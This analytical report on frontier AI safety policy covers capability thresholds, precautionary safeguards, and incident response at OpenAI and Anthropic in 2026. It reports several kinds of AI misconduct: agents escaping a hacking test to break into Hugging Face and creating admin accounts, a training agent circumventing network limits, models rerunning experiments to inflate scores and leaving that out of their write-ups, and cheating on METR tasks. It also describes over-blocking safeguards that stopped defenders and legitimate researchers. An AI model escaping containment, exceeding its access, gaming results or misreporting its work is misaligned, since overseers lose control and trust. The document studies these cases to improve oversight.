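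Anthropic uses the definition to decide when AI has dramatically accelerated AI research. The pace of progress must be double both what the company would expect and the fastest pace it has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research caused a substantial part of the acceleration. These conditions make sense for determining whether AI is responsible, but they matter much less for the timing of tests, because a speedup from a sudden glut of chips would use up the margin just as quickly.

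Effective scale is only a rough guide to danger, though. A fourfold increase might barely improve a model's ability to help with a weapon, or it might get the model past the hardest step. A forecast made before training can help. Staff write down the scores they expect on dangerous tasks and decide how big a miss would make them stop, then test partly trained versions against those predictions.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) shows both the promise and the limits of predicting a model's capabilities from smaller models. Using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power, OpenAI accurately predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of coding problems. But on another task, larger models had been getting worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the AI research abilities of its Mythos 5 model were on the expected trendline. Such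 a report is more informative if the company has already recorded what trendline it expected and how far above it a result would have to be to cause alarm.

### Acting as if a model has crossed a threshold

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless Anthropic could show that the model was far enough below that threshold. The company then had to upgrade the safeguards and run a follow-up assessment to check that they were sufficient, in case the model had jumped two levels at once and needed the next level of safeguards too.

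Anthropic applied the rule to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The evidence in its *System card* (2025) included trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire biological weapons, expert red-teaming, virology tasks and a test of evading the screening of DNA orders. Anthropic later explained that, because results were improving, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic science training to develop such weapons, though it had not shown that the model would. It therefore released Opus 4 with tighter security against theft of the weights and with filters aimed narrowly at weapons work. These were the filters that failed to run on the contractor platforms for eleven months.

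OpenAI took a similar approach to biological risk. In June 2025, as its models approached the "High" threshold, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards, more testing, work with outside experts and extra security. A month later it launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code, and treated it as High. Its *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025) acknowledged that OpenAI had no definitive evidence the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

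In cybersecurity, OpenAI applied the precaution to models it hadn't finished. GPT-5 solved 27% of a set of hacking challenges in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76% in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. In December, OpenAI began planning as though new models could pose a High risk. Coulton's *OpenAI* (2025), a Bloomberg brief, lists the resulting measures: several layers of safeguards, training models to respond safely to harmful requests, work on defensive tools, and an advisory council of security specialists. The planning assumption was a forecast from a steep trend, and it gave the company time to prepare.

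By August 2026, OpenAI had concluded that it could not rule out a "Critical" rating for Astra, one level above the High rating it had given GPT-5.6 Sol. It based this on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. OpenAI announced the conclusion the next day without publishing any scores, so outsiders couldn't tell how close the decision was. It restricted Astra's access to tools and networks, strengthened protection of the weights, began monitoring all its use as an agent, and paused internal work that didn't meet the new standards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

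OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that eleven days later, a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold because OpenAI had not yet moved them to sufficiently secure systems. OpenAI had first published its framework in December 2023, but when it had a model that might be Critical, it was still building some of the isolation required for a Critical model. The pauses in training that followed were partly a way to gain the time that a wider margin would have provided.

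Anthropic handled its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons differently. A model crosses it if it can replace scarce expertise, so that a well-funded team could design and use a new weapon, potentially with consequences as bad as COVID-19, without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross this threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic later concluded, with some uncertainty, that the next version, Mythos 5.1, also fell short of the threshold.

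Interpreting the evidence takes a lot of judgement. MCNAIR's independent *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* noted that Anthropic depended heavily on tests that need a lot of human work. For Mythos 5.2, in November, 13 of the 16 participants in an exercise on viruses that infect bacteria said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model, yet no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agreed that the model had not crossed the threshold but wanted to know what higher number would have triggered it. Without an answer, a developer can see a slightly better result each time and still conclude that the model has not crossed the threshold.

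Because of this uncertainty, Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, with almost all biology queries blocked, as *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes. It also limited direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted users. If a model does cross the novel-weapons threshold, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to a wider set of uses, and it seems to have done a good part of this already.

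The choice of rule matters more for automated research. Under version 3.4, that threshold is met if Anthropic determines that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI has dramatically accelerated progress. The threshold is therefore not met while Anthropic remains uncertain, whereas uncertainty was enough to require the stronger safeguards under the 2025 rule.

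### How continuous progress has been

Developers rely on a margin because they expect the next model to be fairly similar to the last. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Shah, Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, explicitly assumes that general capabilities will not make large, discontinuous jumps as long as inputs like computing power and research effort grow gradually. If that is right, developers can test safeguards on today's models and expect most of the lessons to apply to slightly stronger ones. Progress could still be fast in calendar time, because AI might speed up the research itself. A huge gain from a small increase in inputs would refute the assumption, but a year of rapid gains alone would not.

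Anthropic has used continuity more narrowly, citing the record of its earlier models as evidence that new ones lack harmful goals. In April 2026, it gave this argument less weight for Claude Mythos Preview because the capability gap between that model and Claude Opus 4.6 was larger than the gap between earlier releases. Anthropic still thought the argument provided some evidence.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis in the newsletter Forecasting AI Futures, tried to measure the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in February and Mythos Preview about 161 in April, a gain that had previously taken roughly six months. Estimates of how much the trend sped up depend on where one thinks the change began, largely because there were so few models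 to go on. If it began with Opus 4.6, the pace rose from 15.7 points a year to 67.4, a factor of about 4.3. If it began one model earlier, with Opus 4.5, the pace rose by a factor of only 1.9.

The jump may also have had an ordinary cause. Forecasting AI Futures suggests that Mythos Preview could simply be a much larger model, and that progress might then slow again once computing power returned to its usual trend. That would fit Google DeepMind's assumption quite well, because a big increase in inputs would have produced a big increase in capability. Anthropic's internal benchmarks might also exaggerate the gain.

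The unreleased Model 2 was a smaller step, only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's index, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. A planner who looked only at the index would have missed most of the gain in the ability that matters for automated research.

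Scores on ARC-AGI-3 look even less continuous. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and the leading models scored under 1%. Eight months later, the best score on the standard setup was about 70%. Some of this jump could come from how tests work. Suppose a task takes ten steps and a model has to get every one right. A model that succeeds at each step 60% of the time completes the task 0.6% of the time, but raising its success rate to 96.5% per step raises its completion rate to 70%. A developer that tracked the steps would see fairly steady improvement, even though the final score barely moved and then jumped.

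Many capability thresholds describe whole tasks, such as carrying out an attack from start to finish without human help. Models could cross such a threshold suddenly even if every underlying skill improved smoothly. To prepare for this, developers can also test the individual steps and treat high success on most of them as a warning.

Some tests of AI capability no longer measure improvement well. Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-Bench, a widely used test of software engineering. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) considers the benchmark effectively saturated because, at that level, errors in the test can matter as much as errors by the model. In August, Axios quoted Anthropic as saying it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete task-based tests no longer captured increases in capability.

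METR had a different problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested. METR normally estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half of the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the estimate for Sol was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400, if it left those attempts out. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

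A growth trigger depends on measurements like these. If nobody can tell whether a model is twice or ten times as capable as the last one, a rule that calls for new tests after fourfold growth may never take effect. Testing by date is a cruder rule, but it works even without reliable measurements of capability.

### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that the chance of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. The model had already reached the ceiling of most of the company's tests of autonomy, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it.

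The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The survey would therefore have produced the same result whether all 16 people thought the chance was 40% or 1%, but only 1% would support a rating of "very low".

Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they meant, and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. According to METR, one of the five never directly answered the question again. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. It also objected that the survey introduced the key question with a reference to capabilities "we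 don't expect to see".

METR doubted that staff could judge this well in any case. In a 2025 trial, it had found that experienced programmers thought AI tools had sped them up when the tools had slowed them down. It recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1%, along with measures that might give earlier warning, such as changes in algorithmic efficiency.

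A more basic objection was that Anthropic had argued only against full automation. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously. The safety margin calculations also show that a partial speed-up is enough to outrun a fourfold margin.

METR agreed that the risk was very low because of evidence from outside the report, including its own evaluations and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field. That is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but much of it didn't exist when Anthropic released the model, so it couldn't have supported that decision. The review also came too late to help with the next decision, since Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview a month earlier, and it did not cover that model.

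Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested research ability more directly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether a model could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The published method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the paper on this method, each had 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips, no internet access, and instructions to develop a new technique that beat a strong existing one.

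Neither model came close to matching the human method's gain. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of it, but its method made training much slower and part of the gain came from repeated runs. After adjusting for both, Owen and Bye estimated the figure at 15%, and the remaining gain seemed to come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

Both models had also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its write-up. A developer that uses models to help measure its progress could therefore overestimate it, and would need people to check the work.

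Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, appeared to have learned about the technique in training but still didn't match it. This suggests that carrying out a research idea was a bottleneck, as well as coming up with one. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar gap. Agents could do the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had worked on those questions rejected the results.

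These are good reasons to doubt that the models of mid-2026 could replace a research team. But Epoch's test covered only one technique and required models to do the whole project alone, so it is much weaker evidence of how much they speed up people who choose the ideas and check the results. According to thezvi, METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. That estimate was for an internal model later than Mythos 5.2, but thezvi thinks the two are close enough that Anthropic could not confidently say Mythos 5.2 was below its threshold for automated research.

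If a factor of 1.9 applied to the whole pace of progress, effective scale would grow about 65-fold a year, or 8-fold between six-month tests. It might not apply, because faster research is only one input, and version 3.4 warns that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. Computing power could limit progress, for example. Even with this uncertainty, a schedule built for threefold growth between tests is now risky.

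### The cost of false alarms

Testing more often also produces more false alarms. As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer assesses its models in three areas, and each assessment has an independent 10% chance of wrongly indicating that a model might have crossed a threshold. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 47% with two rounds of tests and 72% with four. A developer that acts whenever it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold should therefore expect fairly regular false alarms and plan for them.

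Some of the burden falls on the developer. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored, and said that its stricter security had brought great cost and delay to its research. The delay to release seems to have been manageable. GPT-6 Astra was available by early October, when Epoch published its results. If this is the model OpenAI meant in August, it came out within about two months of the announcement.

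Safeguards also hinder people doing legitimate work. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), the model's safeguards took effect in less than 5% of sessions on average. Suppose the figure is 5% and one session in 100,000 is dangerous. Even if the safeguards catch every dangerous session, only one in 5,000 of the sessions they interrupt would be dangerous. Anthropic reduced the harm by passing blocked requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them, but that won't help a vaccine researcher who needs the stronger one.

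Developers can narrow broad precautions later. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with a fall of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust. If so, more than half of the earlier blocks added no protection, and users had requests refused unnecessarily because Anthropic was not yet certain where to draw the line.

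In cybersecurity, a false alarm can also increase risk, because a developer that withholds a model too long may leave flaws unfixed that someone else will find with another model. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks told Help Net Security that a capability barely helps the industry when only 200 organisations have it, and that wider access lets defenders work at the same speed as attackers. This risk is a stronger reason to give vetted defenders early access, as both Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to do, than to ignore an uncertain test.

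Missing a real jump is usually worse than a false alarm, because the developer can lift a restriction but can't undo an attack or recover stolen weights. The best first response to an uncertain result is therefore quick and reversible, such as isolating the model and monitoring it more closely while staff run better tests. More expensive steps can wait for those tests if the isolation is good enough. Version 3.4 suggests that it might be sensible to set earlier, more easily measured thresholds for automated research, with less demanding safeguards.

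A precaution also needs criteria for ending it. No test can prove that an ability is absent, so a developer that waits for certainty may never lift a restriction, and one that finds the restriction too burdensome will be tempted to redefine the threshold. thezvi expects companies to redefine a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and would rather they kept to it despite the burden. Companies do sometimes learn that a threshold was badly drawn. They can more easily show that this is why they changed it if they wrote down beforehand what evidence would justify lifting the safeguards.

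## Preparing to respond when a worst case happens

A developer can usually choose when to pause work as a precaution, but in an emergency it has to act at once, so it needs to settle the details beforehand. A response plan needs a trigger, a person with authority to stop the work, a tested way to stop it, a list of whom to tell, and conditions for restarting. Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 tested all of these, and the company has published a fair amount about what went wrong.

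### What developers publish about their plans

OpenAI summarises its AI Safety Incident Response Plan in its Frontier Governance Framework. The company may learn of a possible incident from automated monitoring, staff, users, regulators or the press. Staff then decide whether it counts as a safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to tell. Response teams contain the problem and look for the cause, and the company determines whether it must report the incident to the authorities. The summary doesn't specify how severe an incident has to be before work stops, or who gives the order.

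After the first incident, OpenAI promised to fill these gaps. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), it said a new protocol would list which behaviour staff must escalate and which teams must take part. The protocol would also specify who can pause work, isolate systems, notify affected outsiders and approve a restart. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards from training to release. The table combines these documents with press accounts of them.

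| Part of the plan | What to settle beforehand | What OpenAI had published by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which events start the response without a debate | A likely breach of a critical security boundary pages staff, and a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that it has reached the internet |
| Authority | Who can stop work at 3 a.m., and who stands in for them | The safety, security and research staff who get the page |
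| Means | A switch that someone has tried on real jobs | Control Room, a central system that cuts off a model's output |
| Contacts | Names and numbers at other companies and agencies | Reports to authorities by the legal deadlines, and a promised rule on who notifies affected outsiders |
| Restart | What evidence is enough, and who accepts it | Approval job by job, with safety documentation for frontier training |

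The automatic stop in the first row comes from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, since replaced, Anthropic said it would write procedures for three emergencies: a pause in training because a model had reached a threshold, a security breach involving model weights, and a severe jailbreak of a released model. It also promised to run exercises to test its readiness. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), Anthropic has focused more on testing whether AI monitors can spot sabotage than on shutting systems down automatically. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind aims to inform government authorities if a model reaches one of the framework's thresholds and poses a material, unmitigated risk to public safety. This establishes one group to contact, but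 the framework mostly covers how to respond to test results, which allows more time than an emergency already under way.

*Deployment Corrections* (2023), by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams, recommends that developers prepare a range of responses for released models, from restricting some users or features to withdrawing the model completely. A hospital or a bank may depend on the model, so a manager whose only option is to shut it off may wait too long to do so.

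### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models got out of an internal hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had assumed that the isolated test environment would keep the agents off the internet, and it had focused its monitoring on uses of its models that it considered riskier.

The first warnings came well before the break-in. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to the hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

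On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed a shared service, staff found that the agents had taken administrator-level control of it. Staff took the service offline, removed the exposed credentials and rebuilt it, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the people leading the response didn't know about the message board or understand how much the contact between agents mattered.

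The agents were back on the internet by 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face caught the intrusion with its own monitoring and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI discovered that its own agents were probably the attackers only on 20 July, after another alert on 19 July led it to investigate further. It told Hugging Face that day and the public the day after.

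OpenAI's detection was patchy, but it had raised several alarms before any break-in. OpenAI seems to have lacked a rule that a test ends when an agent reaches the internet. Without one, each group of responders had to judge how serious the problem was, and those in July did so without knowing what colleagues had seen in May.

Stopping the agents was slow too. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all jobs using that family of models. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives, but on 29 July staff found and shut down one more version from the same family. A company can't reliably stop a model unless it knows everywhere the model is running, so a list of running copies belongs in the response plan.

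OpenAI paused work on more than the models involved. It first halted research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools that could reach the internet, then let them resume one at a time under stricter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, partly because the assessment of Astra was uncertain. On 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold.

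OpenAI says that its new monitoring, which reads models' reasoning as well as their actions, would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve how well the monitor catches this kind of behaviour, so it might do worse on a new kind. An earlier page would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and the test had continued after the alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in.

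### The September incident

A real incident tested the new arrangements on 20 September. An agent in training, working without internet access, was trying to identify the author of a blog post. It got around the network restrictions and asked a public chatbot for help.

OpenAI had written a safety case for this training, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the work is safe enough to do. In it, OpenAI assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. The first assumption was wrong, but the second held for this agent. The monitor raised an alert about 15 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai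 avansate modele AI*.

An automatic stop failed to end the run, and staff didn't shut it down by hand until about two and a half hours after the alert. 新京报's *OpenAI呼吁"踩刹车"背后* (2026) reports that the team was confused about whether to pause.

When OpenAI looked back, it found other agents that had reached outside services in the same way, and its monitoring had underrated the severity of some of these cases. In some, Mediafax reports, the reviewing system had treated the agent's failure to get the information it was seeking as evidence that it hadn't got out. 新京报 adds that a separate monitor for unusual network traffic didn't cover this training environment. The second assumption in the safety case was therefore also wrong, although OpenAI's monitoring had caught the incident that exposed it.

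The September incident did far less damage than the July one, but in some ways it was a more worrying test of readiness. OpenAI could partly blame incomplete monitoring for what happened in July. In September, the alarm came quickly and a reviewer was at work within minutes, but the run continued for hours because the automatic stop failed and nobody was sure what to do next.

OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume only after staff had confirmed that they had closed the gap and had then done more red-teaming. Training resumed on 1 October after a pause that IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) puts at 11 days. It now takes place without live internet access, and OpenAI said it would begin a new run rather than continue the one that had gone wrong.

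Stating the conditions at the time of the pause was good practice because it makes them harder to weaken later. The September conditions were also stricter than OpenAI's written rule for models with Critical capabilities, which requires the company only to specify adequate safeguards, not to build and test them. The weakness of the conditions was that OpenAI decided for itself when it had met them.

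OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, says that frontier reinforcement learning runs should need structured safety documentation before they continue. OpenAI later gave four outside groups access to its internal systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. This may help outsiders judge the next restart.

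The most concrete change was Control Room, which OpenAI announced in November. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that every research job gets an ID, which the software running the model uses to check with Control Room that the job still has permission. The software stops producing output for a job within 35 seconds of someone ordering a stop. This process doesn't rely on the job's own code, which researchers change constantly. If Control Room breaks down, the software refuses all requests until the service returns. OpenAI had applied this rule to frontier research by November and planned to extend it to other research within days, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

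This addresses the technical part of September's failure. The other part concerned who makes decisions, and reorganisations can undo preparation for that. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI broke up its Preparedness team days after disclosing the July incident. OpenAI still had its response plan and other safety teams, so this doesn't mean nobody was in charge. But whenever a company disbands a team, someone should check which duties the response plan gave it and reassign them.

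### How an hour compares with the speed of harm

OpenAI's published targets make it possible to work out how long a response should take. The total is

*T* = *d* + *a* + *j* + *h*,

where *d* is the time before monitoring picks up the activity, *a* is the time to alert staff, *j* is the time they have to judge whether the alarm is false, and *h* is the time to halt the model. OpenAI aims for *a* to be at most 30 minutes. It also gives staff 30 minutes for *j*, after which it expects them to pause the work unless they are sure that the alarm is false. Control Room makes *h* at most 35 seconds. If *d* is zero, the total is 60 minutes and 35 seconds.

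Nearly all of this hour is for noticing a problem and deciding whether to stop. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only after a person or system orders a stop, and that OpenAI has published no independent test results for the switch. In September, the alert took 15 minutes, and the decision and halt took about 150 minutes. A faster switch would have saved little of that time. However, according to The Insider, the monitor can now trigger a stop itself. If it had done so in September and the switch had worked, the agent would have lost access to the model in under 16 minutes.

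Whether an hour is fast enough depends on the scenario. The second and third rows of the table use invented figures.

| Scenario | Speed | Situation after about an hour |
|---|---|---|
| The July break-in | Under 13 hours from one foothold to administrator access across several of Hugging Face's clusters | About 8% of that time has passed |
| Theft of a 1-terabyte set of weights over a 10-gigabit-per-second link | About 13 minutes | The thief has had a full copy for three-quarters of an hour |
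| A swarm of agents that doubles every 10 minutes | Six doublings an hour | The swarm is 64 times as large |
| A biological attack planned with a model's help | Weeks or months | Very little has changed, but the attacker may already have the instructions |

The 13-hour figure comes from Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Responding within an hour would have been fast enough to prevent most of that escalation if the alert had come near the beginning.

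No realistic amount of practice would make people fast enough to stop the theft, so the developer has to slow the copying. To make copying a terabyte (8,000 gigabits) take longer than the full response, the developer would have to limit the outgoing link to about 2.2 gigabits per second, or 1.8 if monitoring needed 15 minutes to notice the theft. Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing data for this purpose in May 2025. An automatic stop is more useful against the swarm. If monitoring triggered the stop after 15 minutes, the swarm would be about three times its original size instead of 64 times.

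Cutting off the model also doesn't undo what its agents have already done. In July, responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts the models had created and disable 311 repositories the models had used for messages. Control Room has no effect on stolen passwords or programs agents have left on other people's computers, and it can't stop a stolen copy of the model or someone else's open-weight model. The plan therefore needs a second time budget for cleanup, which should include the time other companies take to respond.

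### How to run a tabletop exercise

A tabletop exercise is a rehearsal in which decision-makers talk through an unfolding emergency. It takes little effort and shows whether people agree about who decides what. The participants should be the people who would respond in a real emergency: the engineer on call, the researcher whose work might have to stop, security, legal and communications staff, and an executive who can approve expensive decisions. A facilitator runs the session, another person takes notes, and one or two people play outsiders such as an affected company or a regulator.

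In an exercise, the facilitator gives out new information in stages and doesn't say how the scenario ends. July's events would make a good exercise for another developer because the early signs looked ordinary.

| New information | Decision to record | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in a hacking test are scanning the internal network | Stop the test or let it run? | Let it run |
| A shared service crashes, and staff find an account that no employee created | What would make it safe to restart? | Restarted hacking tests two days later |
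| Another company announces a break-in by unknown AI agents | Could they be ours, and who will check? | Asked whether its own data was safe |
| The other company's stolen credentials match some found in our own investigation | Whom do we call, and what do we shut down? | Told the company that day and the public the next |

At each stage, the record should show what people decided and when, what they knew at the time, and who had the authority. The facilitator can make the exercise harder by telling the person with authority to sit out the first half hour, or by giving an important fact to only one participant. In July, the responders might have understood the crash differently if they had heard from a team that had seen the message board in May. An exercise that gives everyone all the information would miss that problem.

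Afterwards, each fault needs an owner, a deadline and a date for checking the repair. A plan such as "The head of monitoring will put all reports of unauthorised internet access in one log by 1 March, and we will test it with a fake report" is much easier to check than "Improve communication between teams".

Discussing an emergency plan can't show whether the equipment it relies on works. A 2006 guide to exercises for computer systems, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes tabletop discussions from functional exercises, in which staff carry out their duties in a simulated emergency. Participants in a discussion would probably have assumed that OpenAI's automatic stop, which failed in September, would work. Running a harmless job that should trigger the stop could have shown that it didn't work. A developer needs both kinds of exercise, and should repeat the functional ones whenever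 it changes its systems.

Few AI exercises have public findings. In June 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA brought together officials, AI companies and security firms for an exercise. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) describes it as the first joint simulation of a cyberattack on a critical AI system. Participants told Axios that such an attack would need a different playbook from an ordinary hack. CISA held a second exercise that September and published a playbook in January 2025, with checklists of what companies should voluntarily share about an AI security incident.

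In RAND's robot insurgency exercise, participants played senior US officials facing a huge AI-driven cyberattack. The response they favored depended heavily on who or what they thought was responsible. This can take days to establish. In the July incident, Hugging Face and OpenAI were both investigating, but four days passed between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's discovery that the agents were its own.

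### Rehearsing the political aftermath

Companies are also preparing for the public's reaction. Curi's Axios article of 9 October 2026, which Ya Libnan (2026) republished, reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe. They were red-teaming worst cases, but their planning focused mainly on racing to educate members of Congress. The executives knew that regulation had no chance of passing at the time and wanted to shape the laws politicians would turn to after a disaster. They expected Democrats to try to shut AI down quickly but to find it difficult, partly because so much of the economy depends on building AI infrastructure.

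OpenAI replied that its teams work through a range of scenarios in "preparedness exercises", and Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI's reply suggests that the work goes beyond lobbying, but the company did not say what the exercises had found or fixed, so it is unclear how much of the work is meant to prevent harm.

Containing harm and managing the political reaction require different preparation. A company can do well in an exercise about responding to Congress even if nobody there knows how to halt a model. The two jobs can also conflict. A security team wants to warn other companies as soon as it suspects a problem, while a communications team may prefer to wait until it understands what happened. It would be sensible for the person in charge of containment to decide whether to warn affected outsiders, and for the communications team to comment on the wording without being able to delay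 the message.

Some political preparation is useful to the public. Legislators who have to write a law in a week will write a better one if someone has already explained how models run and where they can be stopped. Axios reports that proposals for a compulsory kill switch have support in both parties and from some companies, but experts have questioned whether anyone could turn off all AI systems. It would be better to settle that question before a crisis. Companies may recommend rules that suit them, so legislators should hear from other experts as well.

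### When prevention has already failed

Safety frameworks mostly describe how to keep a dangerous model from causing harm. Critics object that they include too little preparation for responding if harm happens anyway. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argued that controlling who can build and use a given capability gets harder as costs fall and more developers acquire it, so society also has to get better at defending itself and recovering. Even a company that fully follows its own framework can face an emergency caused by someone else's model.

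This criticism is fair to the written frameworks, but less fair to what OpenAI has built since July. Control Room and the 30-minute rule both assume that some agents will get past the earlier safeguards. But they protect OpenAI's own research systems and do much less for the victims of an attack, who may have to respond before they know which company's model is involved.

According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Hugging Face's security team tried to use Claude models to analyse logs from the attack, but safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. The team instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own hardware. Developers could prevent this problem by vetting emergency responders in advance and giving them accounts with fewer restrictions.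 These accounts would need strong protection because attackers would want access to them too.

Other proposals would have companies respond together. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett suggested that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should pause and notify its rivals, who would then pause similar work until everyone understood the problem. They described several versions, from voluntary pauses to legal requirements, and warned that an agreement among competitors could break antitrust law. The same idea could apply to incidents, because if one company's agents find a way out of a widely used test environment, others using that software need to know within hours, whether or not they stop training.

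Governments would need powers as well as information. An opinion piece in The Progressive, *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* (2026), criticizes California for making companies report AI catastrophes without giving any government body the power to act on them. It calls for emergency legislation that politicians can draft now and pass when needed. Drafting early would avoid some of the mistakes of writing law in a panic. But a law written for a cyberattack may not suit a pandemic, so the most useful provisions to prepare are probably those that any emergency would need, such as who can order a company to stop and how the company can appeal.

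### What companies have to report

Existing law mostly requires companies to report an incident to the authorities after discovering it. Deadlines vary by jurisdiction and type of harm.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
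| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | A safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | A death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

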